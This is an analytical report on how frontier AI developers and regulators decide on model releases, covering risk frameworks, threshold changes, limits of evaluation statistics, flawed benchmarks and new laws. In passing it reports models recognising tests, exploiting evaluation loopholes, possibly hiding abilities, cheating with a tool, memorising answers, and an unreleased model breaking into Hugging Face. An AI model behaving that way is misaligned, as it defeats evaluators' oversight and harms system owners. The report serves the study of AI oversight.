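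Finally, the developer writes down what it thinks the results mean. To assess misalignment, the danger that models act on goals nobody intended, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases its argument on tests, experience with earlier models and knowledge of how it trained the new ones, so no single score determines the conclusion. In one section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment. This may catch mistakes, but Anthropic warns in its policy that advanced systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

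### Who advises, who decides and who can object

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The procedure has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only after deciding. However, the board and the Trust must both approve any decision that depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other companies already create.

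Later versions changed some of these powers. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. Version 3.0 required comments from "separate internal reviewers", but in version 3.4 Anthropic promises only to seek comprehensive feedback inside the company. Version 3.4 also stopped guaranteeing the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and instead guarantees it to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a board member must receive any such report about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

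Anthropic issues risk reports every three to six months, not with every model. It must provide a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Whether a model gets its own analysis therefore depends partly on the judgment of the company that wants to release it.

Meta gives most of the power over releases to two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. They assign the risk level and decide whether to approve the model, order more tests or require better safeguards. One passage lets either of them approve a deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Since the Director works under the Chief AI Officer, the Chief AI Officer probably has the last word. Employees can report breaches confidentially, but all reports, including those about the two officials' own decisions, eventually reach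 both of them and an internal governance team.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company isolates models during research, tests and monitors them closely when employees start using them, and adds protection against misuse before offering them to outsiders.

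Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds can be released externally only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under Amazon's framework of February 2025, the team that runs the tests reports any crossed threshold to senior managers, including the chief security officer, and senior leadership must approve the safeguards before deployment.

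| Company | Who prepares the case | Who decides | What a crossed threshold requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and the Trust | Planned safeguards and reports, with delay only in certain situations |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, whom the board can overrule | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" |
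| Google DeepMind | Teams that write the safety case | A corporate governance body | An adequate safety case before outside release |
| Meta | Risk assessors and reviewers from several fields | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Validated safeguards before deployment |
| Amazon | The team that runs the tests | Senior leadership | Approved safeguards before deployment |

None of these companies approves or blocks a release based on a test result alone. Crossing a threshold limits what the decision-makers may do, but they also decide whether the model has crossed it, and the company can change the threshold.

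### Failing to find an ability

When a model does badly on a dangerous task, a cautious developer says only that the evaluation did not show the model to be capable. Concluding that the model lacks the ability takes much more evidence.

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 78% of the time. The model may also have failed because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time.

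The frameworks therefore need a rule for uncertain cases. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, required "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold, so the company had to take more precautions if it couldn't make that case. Version 3.4 requires outside review of heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, and a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold led to more precautions under version 2.0 but doesn't under version 3.4.

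A developer can also build in a safety margin by acting at a warning level set below the dangerous one. Anthropic's first policy measured the margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The company was to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and its tests were to leave a sixfold buffer. After a model passed, effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5.

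This works only if the developer can predict how abilities grow with effective compute, and Anthropic found that it couldn't do so confidently. In 2024 it admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Version 2.0 of its policy replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate how further training would affect the results. Without a number, outsiders have difficulty judging whether the margin is large enough.

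### A threshold that the tests could no longer settle

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one threshold in its policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out, according to its system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model. When tests stop being informative in this way, a developer may turn to human judgment, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

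The survey drew on knowledge the tests had missed. People who work with a model every day notice if it loses track of a long project or misunderstands what matters to the team. But only 16 people answered, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Even if they were a random sample, which is doubtful, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about 17% of their colleagues disagreeing.

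Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, because the precaution no longer depended on 16 people being right.

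Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold. Over the following months Anthropic changed the wording twice more.

| Date | How Anthropic described the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research work (a separate, higher threshold covered dramatic acceleration) |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
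| April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A constant or slowing overall pace does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI |

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Over two such years, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). To double the rate, the company would have to achieve that 81-fold increase in a single year.

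The July change concerned cases where AI speeds up research while something else, such as a shortage of good ideas, slows it down. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI restores it to the old pace, then AI has doubled the rate but the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic argues, reasonably, that the threshold should catch runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace is not. But the August risk report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, only a week after the revision took effect, and redefining a threshold so close to an assessment invites suspicion even if the reasons are good.

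### What an outside evaluator made of the same evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the August report with access to confidential material. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

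METR also measured the pace itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Someone who wants proof that progress has doubled won't find it in those numbers, because 1.5 is below 2. Someone who wants proof that it has not doubled won't find it either, because 2.8 is above 2. The decision depends on which of the two Anthropic has to prove. (The policy also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.)

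In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated a much larger effect, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates can't be compared directly with the threshold, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When staff were asked in February whether a model could replace a junior colleague, their answer favoured release, but nobody could have inferred from it how much faster they would feel a few months later.

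On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic judge by the expected pace of progress across models as well as by what one model can do.

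Acting on a forecast restores some of the safety margin that the old buffer was meant to provide. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it recognized a past acceleration only afterwards. However, forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

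### What changes once a model crosses a threshold

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests for misalignment and risk reports that an outside party reviews. Anthropic only recommends that the industry meet the stricter standard, which calls for a strong argument that even a state-backed team or a malicious insider couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

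Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over all competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The second is when every competitor with comparable models can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Neither promise applies if even one competitor with comparable models cannot make that argument, though Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

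A threshold had more immediate effects at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company thought a model called Astra might be reaching the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused deployment-focused training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many Astra-related research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI was also responding to a recent incident in which a separate unreleased model broke into Hugging Face.

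On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards but did not rule out releasing the model.

OpenAI announced in August that it was also rewriting the framework. The changes it described were stricter, which eases the suspicion that can arise when a developer changes its rules just as a difficult model reaches a threshold. Much of the old text also dated from 2023, when nobody had a model like Astra to test. The new precautions are expensive, with Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimating that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

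OpenAI now wants to apply similar scrutiny earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration for now. The Hugging Face break-in happened before any release, which is a good reason to check earlier.

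### Fixed rules and judgment

A fixed rule helps an employee who wants to delay a launch, because it is easier to tell an impatient manager that the model scored above the agreed limit than to argue that it seems dangerous. Outsiders can also see when a company breaks a fixed rule, whereas a promise to test "as appropriate" is nearly impossible to break. Anthropic, for example, once admitted that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The delay was harmless, and by Anthropic's account it improved the tests, but anyone who knew the dates could have identified the breach.

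Rigid rules can also make testing worse. Anthropic found that the three-month interval led its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and extended it to six months. It stopped specifying tests in advance on the grounds that such tests can miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. The case of Opus 4.6 supports this argument, because a rule that treated a high score on the old tests as proof of danger would have forced the company to act on tests it no longer considered informative.

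That doesn't mean the company should decide for itself when the rule stops applying. Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that if a careful developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. But any developer can say this about its rivals, so the argument could justify all of them in going ahead. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

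In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change to its policy openly but argues that it broke promises on which other people had relied. Employees may have joined, and policymakers may have held back, because they believed the company would stop when its rules required it. Anthropic can answer that it always described the policy as a document it would revise. That answers a charge of deception well but a charge of unreliability less well, because a commitment is most useful when it has become hard to keep. In a second post, thezvi concludes that the new policy depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

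Judgment is easier to trust if it sometimes leads to a refusal. Executives who consider the risks of every model and always decide to proceed raise the same doubt as loan officers who never depart from a score. OpenAI's pauses in August are some evidence that its leaders can say no, although pausing is easier under public scrutiny after a break-in than when nobody outside the company would notice.

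A developer could combine the two approaches by fixing the review process in advance and letting experts decide how to argue each case. It could commit to a date for each review, name the people who must approve, and require outside review whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. It could also apply a new threshold definition only to models whose testing has not begun, so that experts could discard a useless test without discarding the threshold along with it.

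### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in late 2025. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, which suggests that some gaps are common to the whole industry. Among the most widespread gaps were the lack of a stated numerical limit on acceptable risk and the lack of a capability threshold at which development would pause.

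In the December 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, a panel of experts graded companies on their wider conduct as well as their frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D.

Even the leading companies do poorly in both assessments, but the assessments predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and Meta's second version. They also can't reliably predict how a company will behave, because SaferAI scored written texts, and a company earns points for a promise whether or not it later keeps it. Anthropic's commitment to pause was still in force during the research, but the company dropped it within months.

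### Employees who doubt that the process will hold

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

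Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and said that their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Mills doesn't name the sources, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist, so the report can't show how common these views are. The concerns still matter because the frameworks rely on employees to draft the assessments, criticise them and report breaches. The employees who know the evidence best may stop objecting if they expect their objections to fail.

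An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson said who could stop a release if the executives wanted to go ahead.

Some of Mills' sources discussed keeping the strongest models inside the companies. That would prevent misuse by the public, but employees would still use the models for research, including research on their successors. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If that is right, the decision to let employees use a model needs the same scrutiny as a public release. Under its policy, Anthropic has up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it identifies a significantly riskier internal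 model.

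## What an evaluation result can and cannot support

A good test score may not reassure employees who know the evidence and doubt that a model is safe, and often it shouldn't. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model will help people break into computer networks. Testers send it 1,000 requests for such help, and it refuses every one. This perfect score is weaker evidence than it may seem of what will happen once millions of people use the model.

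### What 1,000 clean trials prove

A model may still be able to do a task it has failed 20 times, and may still fail after passing 1,000 trials. If it fails each request independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, or about 3/n. A perfect score on 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would produce about 30,000 failures in 10 million similar requests.

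That figure is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to 10 failures in 10 million uses, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure among the original 1,000 trials would have raised it to about 47,000.

The calculation also assumes, among other things, that the requests are independent. Testers may write a few dozen scenarios and reword each one many times. If the 1,000 requests are 50 scenarios in 20 wordings each, and the wording never changes the outcome, the developer has in effect run 50 trials. The bound is then nearly 6%, or almost 600,000 failures.

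The test requests also have to resemble what users will send. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations that people had held with an earlier model and had the new model write a new final reply to each. These conversations are much closer to a random sample of real use than invented prompts are. OpenAI warned that the results described one point in time, because users' requests change. A better model may change them further, since users will bring it harder problems.

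The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, because someone who wants help with a break-in keeps trying different wordings until one works, then reuses it and perhaps shares it. For misuse, the average failure rate matters less than how long a determined person needs to find a failure, which jailbreak bounty programmes try to measure.

Running each task only once also hides how much a model's results vary between runs. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, which tests AI agents on handling emails, bills and calendars. The researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. A model with an 80% chance of success on every task would succeed three times in a row only 51% of the time, so a model with a respectable average can still often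 fail a user who needs the same job done every week.

### Benchmark scores and real work

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. The research group Epoch AI compares models with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one number. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index. Epoch also gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

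Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in October in which each model got 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research, with about as much background as a new employee would have. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and attempted each task once, without help. Benchmarks rarely require this much of a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmark designers often want to separate new models from old ones rather than compare them with people, and tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Some developers also train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

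The main weakness of the hand-graded result is its small number of tasks. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points (a guess). The margin of error on the average gap would then be about 20 points, so a 17-point difference could be luck. Epoch's test measures something more relevant than the index does, but less precisely. The finding that no model met the standard is safer because it doesn't depend on the gap.

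A single index can also hide differences that matter for a particular use. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The overall score can also change. Mantell and Stewart put GPT-6 Astra at 169 in late October, presumably because Epoch had added results or adjusted the scale. If the developer had set a cut-off at 168, the model would have crossed it without itself changing.

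### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to explore unfamiliar games and work out the rules. It scored 99.9% when OpenAI connected it through software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Both scores are correct, but they measure different combinations of model and software.

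The higher number is the relevant one for a release decision about a dangerous ability, because customers or thieves could build similar software. A developer that wants to release its model would rather show customers the 99.9% figure, but it has some reason to prefer the weaker set-up for the release decision, much as ABN Amro benefited from giving S&P a low figure for volatility.

The software environment used for testing can also change which model scores higher. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in one environment and worse in another. One of Meta's models scored 56% in the first environment and 38.1% in the second.

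Scores also go out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, dated only from February 2026. A conclusion that models could not do this kind of task would no longer have been true by September. A system can also change after it is tested. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that a model may pass tests of single exchanges and still fail over a long conversation, or after it has stored misleading material in its memory. The paper offers a framework but no new measurements, so it does not show how often short tests miss these failures.

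### Tests that marked correct answers wrong

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI models can fix software. It has 500 real problems from public projects, and a model solves a problem if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI used the results to track progress under its Preparedness Framework but stopped reporting them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision in detail.

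Engineers examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, with at least six people checking each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair failed if its author had picked another name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

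These faults make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original repairs, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. If memorization explains all 31, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, slightly more than the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months.

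Faulty problems lower the score and leaked answers raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. About 82 of the 500 problems had known faults, so a capable model without any leaked answers might have scored only about 84%, and a weaker model that had memorized leaked answers could have matched it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the tests accepted incomplete work.

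OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits. The audits suggest that other benchmarks deserve suspicion until someone has checked them. Mantell and Stewart report that in its latest reviews, Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and could not judge four others because they came with too little information.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use can do well on any number of tests and still behave differently in ordinary use, just as a driver who slows down only near speed cameras will have a clean record however many cameras there are. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from ordinary use more often, that they also exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

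OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already listed this awareness, in its material on the earlier model, as one of the limits on what its alignment results show. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that if tests become more misleading with each model, then similar scores for old and new models mean that developers are losing ground.

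A model's awareness of being tested is also hard to measure. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized the test less often, or it may have recognized it just as often but mentioned it less.

More trials of the same kind don't solve this problem. The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the model treats test requests like real ones. If it doesn't, even a million clean trials show only how it behaves when tested. Making the tests more realistic can help. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing evaluations with a probability of 99.72%, and that a method called Deployment Simulation, which recreates real conditions of use, sharply lowered that probability. OpenAI said that the method accurately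 predicted the risk of most types of attack. But for one type, in which GPT-5.4 cheated by using a calculator tool, the prediction was wrong by a factor of ten or more.

A model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and still refuse for the same reasons it would have in real use. But the developer needs evidence that the reasons were the same, and the refusal rate alone can't provide it.

### When an AI model marks the answers

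People take a long time to read thousands of long transcripts, so developers often have an AI model grade them. For example, OpenAI labelled the rewritten GPT-5.4 replies automatically. The score then depends on the grader as well as the model being tested, and it can be hard to tell which of them made a mistake.

AI graders can favor their own work. Hong found that models in Epoch's research tasks preferred their own output to better work by people. If a developer grades a new model with a closely related one, the grader may have the same preferences and miss the same errors.

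The audit of SWE-Bench Pro included two kinds of review. In one, AI agents investigated suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task. The AI-assisted review classified 27.4% of the benchmark as broken, and the engineers classified 34.1% as broken. They disagreed most about lax tests, which let incomplete work through. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The AI agents seem to have been weakest at spotting the fault that most inflates a model's score.

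Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* cites a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that human experts agreed only 71% of the time when grading part of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work.

When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real failures it catches. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful answers in 10,000, and the grader catches 7 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The developer gets about 107 warnings, only 7 of them real. People can check all 107 in a day or two and discard the false alarms, but they won't see the 3 harmful answers the grader missed. A grader that misses 30% of failures also makes a perfect score weaker evidence of safety, because 1,000 trials with no detected failures are then consistent with up to about 43,000 failures in 10 million uses, instead of 30,000.

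### Where a score fits in a safety case

In a safety case, each score supports only part of the argument. The main claim might be that offering the model to the public will not lead to a serious cyberattack. Narrower claims support it, and each needs evidence. In the example, the developer might argue that the model nearly always refuses, that a monitor catches most of what gets through, that staff close offending accounts quickly, and that the model on sale is the one the testers examined. The 1,000 refusals are evidence only for the first of these narrower claims.

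Writing the argument out makes it easier to see the assumption behind combining its numbers. Suppose the model helps with up to 0.3% of requests and the monitor misses 10% of harmful exchanges. Multiplying the two rates gives a ceiling of 0.03%, or 3,000 failures in 10 million uses, which is right only if the monitor works as well on requests that got past the model as on other harmful requests. A request disguised as a classroom exercise may get past both, and then the ceiling stays close to 30,000. To find out, the developer has to test the two safeguards together.

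A safety case can still be a bad argument, and developers usually write their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of one such case, which addressed whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was able to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each worked on the review about one day a week for three months. They came from a volunteer taskforce, a London university and SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks.

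The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had written it only as research. They recommend that a developer state which decision a safety case is meant to support. This matters because an argument written after a decision, or apart from it, cannot have influenced that decision.

The published paper lacked much of the other information the reviewers needed. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition, which included losses above $1 billion. It also did not make clear whether "the model" included the tools and memory that employees would use with it, or whether "internal deployment" meant one research group or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees. The reviewers also asked how long the case would remain valid, since developers work hard to improve some of the abilities that,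 according to the case, the model lacked.

Google DeepMind may have had answers to many of these questions in unpublished documents. It clarified the main claim for the reviewers at the start and could comment on a draft near the end, but had no other contact with them. The reviewers praised the company for publishing its case at all and called the case unusually explicit. It would be unfair to rank developers by the number of faults that outsiders find, because reviewers cannot criticise a case that a company has not published.

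Parts of the reviewers' method are worth copying. Each reviewer read the paper alone before the group discussed it, which kept early opinions from spreading. Two people then took separate branches of the argument and criticised each other's findings. Trying to weigh the evidence mathematically was less successful. It made the reviewers think harder but produced no results they could use directly.

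Time is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the system card for its successor on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later. A three-month review that began on the day of release would have ended after the model's replacement arrived. Reviewers could work faster if they joined before the developer finished its tests, but the developer would have to allow it.

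### Why developers should keep testing

The alternative to an imperfect test is usually someone's impression. When the automated tests of Claude Opus 4.6 stopped being informative, Anthropic relied on the opinions of 16 employees, which outsiders cannot reproduce. Other people can repeat a benchmark and find its faults. OpenAI found faults in SWE-bench Verified by running o3 on the same problems 64 times and having engineers read the ones it kept failing.

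Using the same tasks for every model also shows how performance changes over time. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Even if the judges are somewhat too strict or too lenient, the rise is informative as long as their strictness stays the same.

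Most importantly, tests can reveal a danger while the developer can still act on it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Neither example proves that the safeguards were sufficient, but the companies would have had less reason to add them without the tests.

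Public tests are the easiest for outsiders to repeat, but they are also the most likely to end up in training data. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks, which leak less but make readers rely more on what the company reports. An outside body that keeps its own secret tasks could avoid some of this trade-off.

### Which claims a score can carry alone

| Claim | Is a score enough? | What else the developer needs |
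|---|---|---|
| With this set-up, the model solved 400 of these 500 tasks | Yes | Nothing, if the grading was correct |
| The model can do this dangerous thing | Yes, after one clear success | A check that it had not memorised the answer |
| This model is better than that one at such tasks | Often | The same set-up for both, and enough tasks |
| The model cannot do this dangerous thing | No | Evidence that testers tried hard enough and that the model was not holding back |
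| It will fail in fewer than 0.3% of real uses | No | Requests like those of real users, a reliable grader, and a model that behaves the same outside tests |
| It is safe to release | No | A safety case covering safeguards, users and possible harm |

Because a model can hide an ability it has but can't demonstrate one it lacks, an alarming result may be reason enough to hold it back, while a reassuring result is never enough by itself to justify releasing it. Faulty tests and leaked answers also produce false alarms, and delays can be expensive, so developers might object that this standard is unfair. But a developer can use the delay to check the test, then release the model if the alarm was false. If it releases a model because of a falsely reassuring result, it may not discover the mistake until the model causes harm.

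## Laws and outside evaluators in the release of frontier AI models

Until recently, a company's safety case had to persuade only its own executives. Legislators in Europe and the United States have now begun to regulate the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under all the laws they have passed so far, the developer is responsible for a release, no matter who ran the tests. The laws differ in whether the developer must run tests, reach a certain result, or only publish a plan and follow it.

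### Acceptable risk in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't set a score that the model has to reach in these evaluations.

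The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives more detail. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, while others have to show the Commission that they comply in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk.

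Under that chapter, a developer first writes down how much risk it will accept from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It promises to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, which comes close to requiring a result. But the developer both writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. The Commission's AI Office receives a report on each model, normally by the day of release, and can question the reasoning, but it doesn't approve the model in advance.

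The chapter also requires developers to name who is responsible for what. For example, a board committee might oversee the risks, an executive manage them, and the internal auditors check that the process works. Any fine falls on the company, so naming these people doesn't make them personally liable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also test a model or appoint experts to test it, and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

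### Following one's own plan in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with over 10^26 operations must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't forbid releasing a model that did badly in the assessments. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

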